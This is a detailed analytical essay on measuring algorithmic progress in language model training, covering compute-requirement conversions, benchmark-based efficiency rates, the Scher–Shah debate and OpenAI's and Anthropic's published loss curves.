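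Uneven tuning is another weakness, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that scale matters but points out that the strength of this dependence could itself change with scale, so a pattern found below 1e18 FLOP might not continue above it.

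In every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, the transformer and the 2022 rebalancing account for most of the progress. This main qualitative result is more robust than the estimate of total progress.

### Converting a requirement far above any training run

Of those two inventions, only the rebalancing falls after 2020. Gundlach and colleagues derive its gain from a formula instead of an experiment. They assume that the 2022 scaling law is true and calculate how much computation a developer wastes by following the older rule. Evaluating their formula at several scales gives:

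| Computation under the older rule | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 1e20 FLOP | 1.2 |
| 1.3e22 FLOP | 3.7 |
| 2.5e24 FLOP (PaLM) | 26 |
| 3e34 FLOP (Cotra's medium-horizon anchor) | about 2 million |

This gain would be barely noticeable at 1e20 FLOP, but the formula, taken literally, would cut a requirement of 3e34 FLOP to 1.5e28.

The last row is not a credible forecast, because Cotra didn't assume the older rule. Under that rule, training text grows only as about the 0.37 power of network size. In her formula it grows as the 0.8 power, which is much closer to the equal growth that the 2022 analysis recommends. Dividing her number by two million would therefore mostly correct a mistake she didn't make. The PaLM row is doubtful for a similar reason. Ho and colleagues' revised estimate for a model of that size is 1.6-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know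 which rule many developers followed.

Before applying a gain that depends on scale, one needs to know the original requirement's base year and what it assumed at its own scale. For most published requirements, nobody has written this down.

Gains can also shrink as runs grow. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, cites work in which filtering the training text helps small runs but eventually hurts large ones, until the best policy is not to filter at all. A conversion factor measured on small models could therefore be too high or too low for 3e34 FLOP, and I don't see how anyone could tell which without much larger experiments.

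### Progress compared with what?

A 2020 requirement already assumes the transformer, so the 352-fold gain shouldn't enter the conversion.

An estimate of algorithmic progress can include gains that come only from larger training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a growing budget. The developer's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. Over five years this compounds to an 11.5-fold gain, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at twofold.

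For a conversion from 2020, the right comparison is with the methods of 2020.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses this argument to dismiss most of the eight-month estimate. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the rebalancing, better learning algorithms have cut training computation perhaps tenfold since 2018. That would be an efficiency gain of about 30% a year, or a factor of only 3.7 over five years. He calls himself far from an expert and wrote the piece quickly. His original estimate was three- to fivefold, and he raised it to tenfold after readers listed inventions he had missed.

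Ho and colleagues' equation uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers. If those exponents are too small for transformers, the fit underestimates how much extra computation improved them and attributes some of the improvement to the calendar year. One reader defended the method because the data include many transformers from different years and with different budgets. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same computation, the fit should show no progress after 2018. That is correct in principle, but budgets and dates rose together, as the reader conceded, so the data can't easily separate their effects. I think Byrnes is right about the direction of the error, but his argument doesn't establish its size.

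### An estimate for 2020–2025

Gundlach and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what the inventions dated 2020 or later contributed, though they did not publish one themselves.

SwiGLU appeared in February 2020 and rotary encoding in February 2021. Their separate gains multiply to 1.68. Shrinking that in the same proportion as the four-component test (0.12 OOM measured, 0.55 predicted) leaves 1.12. The 2022 rebalancing adds 3.7 at a 2023 budget. Mixture-of-experts designs are older than 2020, but the comparisons behind the twofold figure date from 2021 onwards, so it seems fair to include them. The product is

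1.12 × 3.7 × 2 ≈ 8.3

or about 11 if the individual training runs are a better guide to how the components interact. An eight-month halving time gives 181.

The comparison is a bit unfair, because the list of inventions stops in mid-2023. From the start of 2020 until then, an eight-month halving time gives a factor of 38, so the list falls short by a factor of 4 or 5 rather than 22.

Mixture-of-experts may be worth much more than a factor of two. Forethought cites one estimate of sevenfold at 1e22 FLOP and another of twentyfold at 1e20, both growing with scale. Using 7 instead of 2 raises the product to 29. But if Cotra's requirement never contained the unbalanced rule, the factor of 3.7 should be removed, which lowers the original estimate to 2.2, below the 5.7 that her two-year halving time implies.

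Two more recent experiments avoid the LSTM problem by starting from GPT-2, a 2019 transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of publicly documented training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 1e19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Newer text was worth a factor of 12 and newer recipes a factor of 3.7. Together they gave a factor of 1.57 a year, or 15 over six years, which is about a third of 44, the product of the two separate factors.

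The other experiment is a public contest to train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that, with the training text unchanged, the winners' methods need about 30 times less computation than the GPT-2-style starting point. That is equivalent to a 1.61-fold reduction each year over 2019–2026.

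He compares this with his own paper's result for small models. The inventions it covers predict a gain of only 2.85 for 2019–2023, while the contest's rate gives 6.77, and he concludes that the paper probably missed some inventions. It may well have, but the 6.77 is weak evidence for that because it is just the seven-year average compounded over four years. The contest only began in 2024, so its records can't show when between 2019 and 2026 the gains occurred. Gundlach also warns that some winning techniques work only at the contest's scale.

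Byrnes guesses that better learning algorithms contributed a factor of 5, and better text a factor of 8, to the roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 over seven years. The remaining factor of 15 came from cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it, neither of which changes the number of FLOP required.

The table extends each of these to 2020–2025.

| Basis | Factor | Equivalent halving time |
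|---|---|---|
| Listed inventions from 2020 on | 8 | 20 months |
| Patel and Han | 9.5 | 18 months |
| GPT-2 contest, unchanged text | 11 | 17 months |
| Byrnes's breakdown for GPT-2 | 14 | 16 months |
| Listed inventions, with threefold better text | 25 | 13 months |
| The same, with sevenfold mixture-of-experts | 87 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues' headline rate | 181 | 8 months |

Most of these factors are close to the 12 and 35 implied by Ho and colleagues' direct comparisons of later models. Dividing Cotra's 3e34 2020-FLOP by factors of 8 to 87 gives 3e32 to 4e33 2025-FLOP, compared with 1.7e32 at the headline rate.

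However, the low rows all describe small models or easy targets, so they are better evidence of what a hobbyist gained between 2020 and 2025 than of what a leading company did.

### What these experiments leave out

The biggest factor Gundlach and colleagues left out of their total is better training text, because they considered their estimate of its gain, at most threefold, too uncertain. Patel and Han's factor of 12 is much larger, partly because they scored models on test questions instead of on predicting text. Text chosen for its educational value can help a lot with exam-style questions but much less with predicting an ordinary web page. They also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to cope with mediocre text.

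Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, describes 2022–2024 as mostly scaling up, and thinks that changes to network designs and optimizers have mattered more since then. An inventory that ends in 2023 would miss those changes.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and dates 26 of them to 2020 or later. (Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the forecaster Matthew Barnett.) Nine of the 26 are faster ways of doing mathematically identical operations, and three are less precise number formats. These 12 save time, memory or money but don't substantially reduce the number of operations. The other 14 might lower a compute requirement, but the paper doesn't estimate how much compute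 any of them saves.

A reader of Byrnes's review made a similar complaint, listing 15 techniques from DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested. One of them, the Muon optimizer, may be worth a factor of two by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these techniques matter but fall outside the 2012–2023 period the paper set out to explain. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a factor for 2025.

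Some techniques help only in large runs. Patel and Han argue that the main value of newer recipes was to make huge budgets usable, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment at 1e19 FLOP can't detect this benefit. Whether the conversion should include it depends on how the base year is defined, and Davidson's definition already includes some of these gains.

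Companies' unpublished methods are harder to assess. The same reader pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher scored as well on a test of everyday reasoning as two openly documented model families from 2023, with about a tenth of the computation. Byrnes suspects the training text explains the difference, since Gopher's developers had about 20 times as much text from books. Whatever the cause, a tenfold lead over public methods existed by 2021, which is evidence of a gap between developers rather than of rapid progress after 2020. A gap that large makes "2020 algorithms" ambiguous, because a compute requirement based on the best private methods of 2020 needs a smaller conversion factor than one based on published methods.

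None of these figures include post-training, and estimates that include some of it show faster progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite work suggesting that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though these models use much more computation each time someone runs them. Forethought thinks the reinforcement learning behind them probably works better at larger scales, but found no conclusive evidence of this. If so, the gain measured on today's models is another that can't simply be applied to a requirement of 3e34 FLOP.

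Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can greatly reduce the computation needed to match an existing model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training computation. Distillation doesn't lower the requirement for the first transformative system, because there would be no equally capable teacher for it to learn from.

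## Rates inferred from benchmark scores

The eight-month halving time applies to the computation a model needs to learn to predict text. Most people care more about whether a model can solve a physics problem or fix a program, and much of that ability comes from post-training. Some researchers therefore compare models by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, and estimate how much less training computation later models need for the same score. These scores reflect post-training as well as pretraining. The resulting rates are faster, with the required computation falling by a factor of about 6 a year in one study and 16 to 60 a year in another.

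### Joining the tests into one scale

Benchmarks wear out quickly. A strong 2025 model gets almost everything right on a 2019 test, while a 2019 model gets almost nothing right on a hard 2025 test, so neither test can compare the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale with the formula

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

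C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models, each with results on at least four benchmarks. Models that took different tests can be placed on one scale because the tests overlap. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links the easy and hard ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set both using WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out which word a pronoun refers to. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about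 0.55 units a year.

### From capability to computation

To turn capability into an efficiency rate, the paper assumes that

C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires models built with the same recipe but different amounts of computation. Only three families, all from Meta and with four models each, had enough data. Their average k is 0.168, so ten times as much computation adds about 0.39 units. The researchers then calculated b for the models that were the most capable at their release, excluding distilled ones, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 5.9, the central estimate is sixfold progress a year.

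Subtracting 0.30 from the total gain of 0.55 units a year leaves 0.25 for extra computation. With a k of 0.168, that gain requires computation to grow about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fourfold growth other researchers have measured.

The weak point is k, as the results for the separate families show.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Reduction per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
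| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

A low k means computation explains little of the improvement, so the formula attributes more of it to algorithms. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their overall range is therefore 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 means no progress.

Other versions of the calculation give rates from 2.7 to 20 times a year. The lowest comes from estimating k across all models instead of within families. It is probably too low, because newer models tend to have more computation and better algorithms, and this version counts some of the gain from algorithms as a gain from computation. Following the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives 9 times a year. Including distilled models gives 5 times a year, so distillation doesn't seem to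 explain the sixfold figure, although developers often don't disclose which models they distilled.

The three Llama families date from 2023 and 2024, and the paper's example models range from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The sixfold rate is therefore mainly evidence about progress from 2023 to 2025.

### Matching an earlier model

In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher uses a simpler method that doesn't need k. He chooses a score, finds the first model to reach it, and lists each later model that reached it with less training computation than any before. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these models' training computation gives a yearly rate. This is a rate of catch-up progress, since it measures how quickly the training computation needed for an existing ability falls.

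Scher took the scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute figures from Epoch AI's database. The table shows his results for the scores included in his weighted average.

| Score reached | Record-setting models | Period | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023–August 2025 | 16 times |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023–April 2024 | 70 times |
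| 15 | 6 | March 2023–July 2025 | 11 times |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023–July 2025 | 9 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024–July 2025 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024–September 2025 | 17 times |
| 35 | 5 | January–September 2025 | 26 times |
| 40 | 6 | January–September 2025 | 17 times |
| 45 | 6 | February–September 2025 | 30,000 times |

The weighted average, calculated in orders of magnitude (OOM), is 1.76 OOM a year, or 57 times, which Scher rounds to 60. The median is 16 times a year, and it also includes three higher scores with only two record-setters each.

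The higher figure depends heavily on the row for a score of 45. Without that row, the average falls from 57 to 25 times a year, and without the row for a score of 25 as well, it falls to 17. The 30,000-fold annual rate is also extrapolated from models that cover only seven months, over which the fitted line falls by a factor of about 300. The three series that span more than two years give rates between 9 and 16 times a year.

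Even those rates may be somewhat high. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass the four lowest scores, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier ChatGPT model, had already passed the lowest. Scher left it out because nobody had published an estimate of its training computation. If it used less computation than GPT-4, the line for that score starts too high and falls too steeply.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were driving Scher's result. Their developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When such a model is the first to reach a score, the next one can easily beat it without any new invention. Shah thought a single average rate would not describe either catching up with Grok or Llama or catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini,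 so each should have its own rate.

Scher replied by repeating the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16 times a year and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. He also pointed to the steep lines for scores of 30, 35 and 40, which include neither model. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong but noted that the fall in the average was large for what was probably the effect of Grok 3 alone.

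Comparing models released close together can give a misleading rate of progress. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, with a similar score and, by Epoch AI's estimates, much less computation, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. *Rosetta Stone* describes a similar case, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the computation. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to a 240-million-fold improvement over a year.

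More broadly, Shah objected that a reliable method shouldn't give such scattered answers. When Scher used only the most trusted compute estimates, his rates for single scores ranged from 1.15 to 19,400 times a year. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but argued that most of the rates were well above the threefold progress he had previously believed in. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

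Scher and Shah ended up making similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 after about 3.8e24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later someone would reach 65 with 1.9e23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted 3e23, about a 13-fold reduction. Shah expected this measure to overstate real progress.

### Why records exaggerate progress

Scher's method picks the model with the lowest estimated computation at each score, so a model whose computation is greatly underestimated sets a record. Wrong entries in the database gave Scher a rate of about 200-fold a year before he corrected them. Overestimates matter mostly when they affect the first model to reach a score.

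Such errors are likely because developers keep most of their training figures secret. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation used to train Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. Overestimating the computation for the first model to reach a score makes progress look faster than it was, while overestimating it for a later model makes progress look slower.

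Real differences between models can have the same effect. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Even after allowing for date and developer, they found that models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much computation for a given score as models at the 90th. With so much variation, the record will tend to fall as developers release more models, even if the typical model doesn't improve.

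In their results, the smallest amount of computation needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in about two years among ten major developers. Including small developers raised the reduction to nearly 8,000-fold. The improvement shared by all developers was only 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, or a factor of roughly 3.5 per year.

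### Training for the test, and thinking for longer

Developers can raise scores by training models on material that resembles the tests, and test questions can leak into training text. Both problems probably grow over time, so they make later models look more efficient than they are. Scher acknowledged both as important limitations.

*Rosetta Stone* checks for the first problem by comparing benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with benchmarks that they hadn't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference small enough that it could be chance. But with a k of 0.168, 0.12 units is equivalent to a factor of two in computation. If that gap had opened over two years, it would account for a factor of about 1.4 in the sixfold yearly progress, leaving a factor of 4.2.

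Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they can score higher with the same training, but each answer takes more computation. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6e24 FLOP to train. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with 7.8e23 FLOP of training, an 11-fold reduction. But the newer model generated about seven times as much text to complete the index, and by Scher's estimate the run cost $38, about 11 times the $3.40 for the older model.

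Scher thinks reasoning counts as algorithmic progress just as the transformer did. He also argues that the cost of answers is often too small to matter, citing a study in which a successful cyberattack with a language model cost about $24. Shah replied that training computation used to be a good proxy for the total cost of an ability, but no longer is with reasoning models. He thought the cost of running models does matter for work near the limit of what they can do.

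Scher's position is right for converting a training requirement, provided the forecast allows the finished system to use as much computation per answer as the benchmarked models did. If the forecast allows less, part of the measured gain is only computation moved from training to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. Scher took such figures as weak evidence that his own rates were too high.

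The scores also include the benefits of post-training, but the FLOP figures mostly leave out the compute it used. Scher thinks post-training compute was below 10% of pretraining compute for nearly all the models in his data, with Grok 4 as an exception. Leaving it out would exaggerate progress for later models with heavier post-training. Anson Ho, who led the *Rosetta Stone* study, therefore describes both studies as covering "mostly pre-training" in Epoch AI's newsletter essay on software progress. He guesses that progress across all training is about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

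### Catching up and getting there first

Unlike the first developer, a developer who wants to match an existing model knows that the goal is possible, may have read how others reached it, and can train on text generated by that model. Scher therefore includes distilled models, which is reasonable for his question but not for a forecast of the first transformative system.

Progress at the frontier isn't necessarily slower than catch-up progress. Old methods might need an enormous amount of compute to match a new model, as with the hardest image-recognition targets, and the new algorithms would then save more compute than any catch-up rate suggests.

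The *Rosetta Stone* paper's sixfold rate comes closer to measuring progress at the frontier. The paper takes the most capable models at each date and estimates how much more computation an unchanged training recipe would need to match them. This assumes that k holds at every scale, which the researchers had too little data to test. The paper also tries a direct method much like Scher's, which gives rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The two papers' estimates therefore differ less when they measure the same quantity.

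Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to computation, and find that growth in computation alone can account for all the improvement at the frontier. In the *Rosetta Stone* figures, however, algorithms account for more than half of the yearly gain. The choice of models explains at least some of the disagreement. Mertens and colleagues start from Llama 2 70B, which Meta released four months after the much stronger GPT-4, and end with GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. This makes computation at the frontier appear to grow nearly 5,000-fold in two years or less, far faster than other estimates.

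Catch-up rates are the right ones for estimating how soon people with smaller budgets could copy a dangerous system. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, uses a range of 3 to 60 times a year for this purpose. If a system first takes 1e26 FLOP to train, three years of progress would reduce that to 3.7e24 FLOP at 3 times a year, or 4.6e20 FLOP at 60 times a year.

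### How far back the rates reach

| Reduction per year | Halving time | OOM per year | 2022–2025 | 2020–2025, if stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 0.78 | 216 (2.3 OOM) | 7,776 (3.9 OOM) |
| 16 times | 3 months | 1.20 | 4,096 (3.6 OOM) | 1 million (6.0 OOM) |
| 60 times | 2 months | 1.78 | 216,000 (5.3 OOM) | 780 million (8.9 OOM) |

Scher's data begin in March 2023, so even the 2022–2025 column extends his rates back more than a year. The last column is not a usable conversion. At 60 times a year, Cotra's medium-horizon requirement of 3e34 2020-FLOP becomes 3.9e25 2025-FLOP, only slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 in 2024.

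There is good evidence that progress was slower before 2024. *Rosetta Stone* found that the best models gained 0.35 capability units a year until about April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a similar change in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures emphasise mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

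To estimate roughly how the change could affect a conversion, suppose that computation grew 4.5-fold a year throughout and contributed 0.25 units a year. Algorithms then contributed 0.10 units a year before April 2024 and 0.44 afterwards. With a k of 0.168, efficiency improved about 1.8-fold a year in the earlier period and 13-fold a year in the later one. Together, the two periods give a 2020–2025 factor of just under 100, instead of 7,776. This is only an illustration, because the date of the change is uncertain and the test that found it often gave false positives on simulated data. But it shows how a sixfold annual average could be far too fast for 2020–2023 and too slow for 2025.

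Comparisons that do reach back to 2020 also give lower rates. Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that was trained with the same amount of computation and did much better on a general-knowledge test. The difference implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year, or 32 to 3,125 times over five years. Patel and Han's retraining experiments, which also used test scores, showed less than a twofold gain a year for small-scale pretraining.

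### Forecasts that fit

Rates inferred from benchmark scores suit a compute requirement that covers all of training and describes what the finished system can do. A forecast based on how well a pretrained model predicts text needs a pretraining rate instead, because a benchmark rate would include savings from post-training, which the forecast's requirement leaves out.

Cotra's requirements cover all the training a transformative system needs, so their conversion should include gains from post-training. This is difficult because most of these measurements start three years after her base year.

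Crox's revision of Davidson's model is a better match. He began with what the finished AI systems of 2024 could do and estimated that full automation needed 5.3 OOM more effective compute than Llama 3.1. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, crossing that gap at a constant rate takes 4.9 years with threefold yearly algorithmic progress and 3.8 years with sixfold. The faster rate also raises the requirement from 2e32 to about 1e33 2022-FLOP, but the gap to Llama 3.1 stays at 5.3 OOM.

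## What the laboratories' loss records say about a constant rate

A single halving time assumes that algorithms improve steadily. Most tests of that assumption rely on published models, because developers have kept their internal measurements secret. In November 2026 OpenAI released its pretraining loss for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022, and Anthropic published a curve of its own in December. OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster in 2026 than in the years before. This acceleration is hard to reconcile with steady progress, but the release doesn't show how much of it came from better algorithms.

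### Thirteen models on one body of code

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models' loss and use it to set shared safety standards. Pachocki gives the figures as log-perplexity, another name for loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A loss of 0.91 therefore means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

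The test text is OpenAI's internal codebase. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model's training, called it their best test because they know it isn't public. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen it in training. Prior exposure to the test text was a problem with about 13% of the models in Ho and colleagues' study.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

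Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). (Cotra wrote the biological anchors report and is now at METR, which evaluates AI models.) In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. METR's range for the ratio is four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

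Even without the 2026 break, a constant rate would describe this record badly. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would have taken more than three and a half years at the earlier line's rate of 0.022 a year, but took far less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the new decline began with GPT-5.3.

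Part of the plateau may be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are. He also reports the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

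Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Similarly, Patel and Han avoided comparing loss on a fixed text because their models had trained on different data. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of downloadable models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and the choice of text hardly changed his main result. This is somewhat reassuring, but he was studying how loss relates to ability, so his result can't rule out that extra code made the 2026 drop at OpenAI larger.

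### From a fall in loss to a saving in computation

If a developer divides computation sensibly between network size and training text, loss roughly follows

L = E + K × C^(−γ)

C is the training computation, K is a constant, and the exponent γ sets how quickly extra computation lowers loss. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computation can remove. Suppose an old model reached a loss of L₁ with C₁ FLOP and a new one reached L₂ with C₂. The old method would have needed more computation to reach L₂, by a factor of

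growth in effective compute = [(L₁ − E) ÷ (L₂ − E)]^(1/γ)

Some of that growth is simply more physical computation. Dividing it out leaves the part due to algorithms and data:

compute-equivalent gain = growth in effective compute ÷ (C₂ ÷ C₁)

OpenAI's loss figures give L₁ and L₂, but a clean conversion also requires E, γ and the compute used for each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

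The missing values of E and γ greatly affect estimates of growth in effective compute. The table uses invented values for both to show how much growth a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would imply.

| Irreducible loss | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.10 | γ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 1,060 | 33 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 556,000 | 745 | 82 |

None of these exponents is implausible. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers on different text. The irreducible loss must be below 0.76, and if OpenAI reaches the range of 0.68 to 0.70 that Pachocki discusses, the irreducible loss must be below that too. Every row of the table meets both conditions.

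The middle entry is a 33-fold increase. If the newer model used ten times as much physical computation as the older one, algorithms and data contributed a factor of 3.3. If both models used the same amount, algorithms and data contributed the full factor of 33. A hundredfold increase in computation would imply that algorithms had become three times worse, which would be a sign that the invented values were wrong.

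The same invented values (E = 0.4, γ = 0.10) convert METR's two slopes into growth rates for effective compute. Near a loss of 0.9, the slope before the break (a fall of 0.022 a year) corresponds to 0.19 OOM of effective compute a year, and the slope after it (a fall of 0.156 a year) corresponds to 1.35 OOM a year. If physical compute did not grow before the break, algorithmic progress would have halved the compute needed to reach a given loss every 19 months. The halving time after the break depends on how physical compute changed in that period.

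| Physical compute after the break | Algorithmic progress | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1.35 OOM a year | 2.7 months |
| 4 times a year | 0.75 OOM a year | 4.8 months |
| 10 times a year | 0.35 OOM a year | 10 months |

In the last row, loss falls seven times faster, but the rate of algorithmic progress less than doubles. The ratio of the two slopes therefore does not equal the ratio of the two rates of algorithmic progress.

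Two models with equal loss would give a much better measurement, because E and γ drop out and only the ratio of their computation remains. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly equal loss. If GPT-5.2 took a tenth of GPT-4's computation, the halving time over that period was about ten months. A flat loss record is therefore compatible with rapid algorithmic progress if OpenAI used that progress to train smaller or cheaper models.

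Even full compute figures would not solve the problem of algorithmic gains that grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, wants AI companies to publish data that would help separate these gains from those due to new ideas.

### Faster research or a delayed release

Cotra and colleagues found the acceleration very striking. It is even more striking given standard scaling laws, under which each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the reducible loss. Steady growth in computation should therefore reduce the loss by less and less. Something must have changed in early 2026, unless the measurement is wrong.

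Faster algorithmic progress is one possible explanation for the jump, and Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. But the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explains most of the jump. By common account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime for a series of larger runs. The timing fits, since Spud and GPT-6.2 are five or six months apart and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

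gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, only that it is the null hypothesis and that METR was wrong to leave it out. That criticism seems fair. The account explains the long plateau as well as the drop, which a sudden improvement in research doesn't. It also combines a rise in computation with a backlog of better methods, and only the second of these belongs in a conversion factor.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how such a backlog could arise under a cap on loss. Researchers would keep finding better methods that their companies couldn't use in frontier runs, and lifting the cap would let those companies catch up very quickly. Two years of failed attempts at larger runs could have had much the same effect at OpenAI. If so, the steep decline should ease once the company has used up the backlog. If it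 continues well into 2027, that would be better evidence of faster research.

### Anthropic's curve and its smaller training runs

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. METR has since added that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits gw's explanation of a delay specific to OpenAI, but a backlog at OpenAI can't explain an acceleration at Anthropic.

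Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 1e26 FLOP to train. Meta reported 3.8e25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and fourfold annual growth would have raised that to about 6e26 by 2026. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

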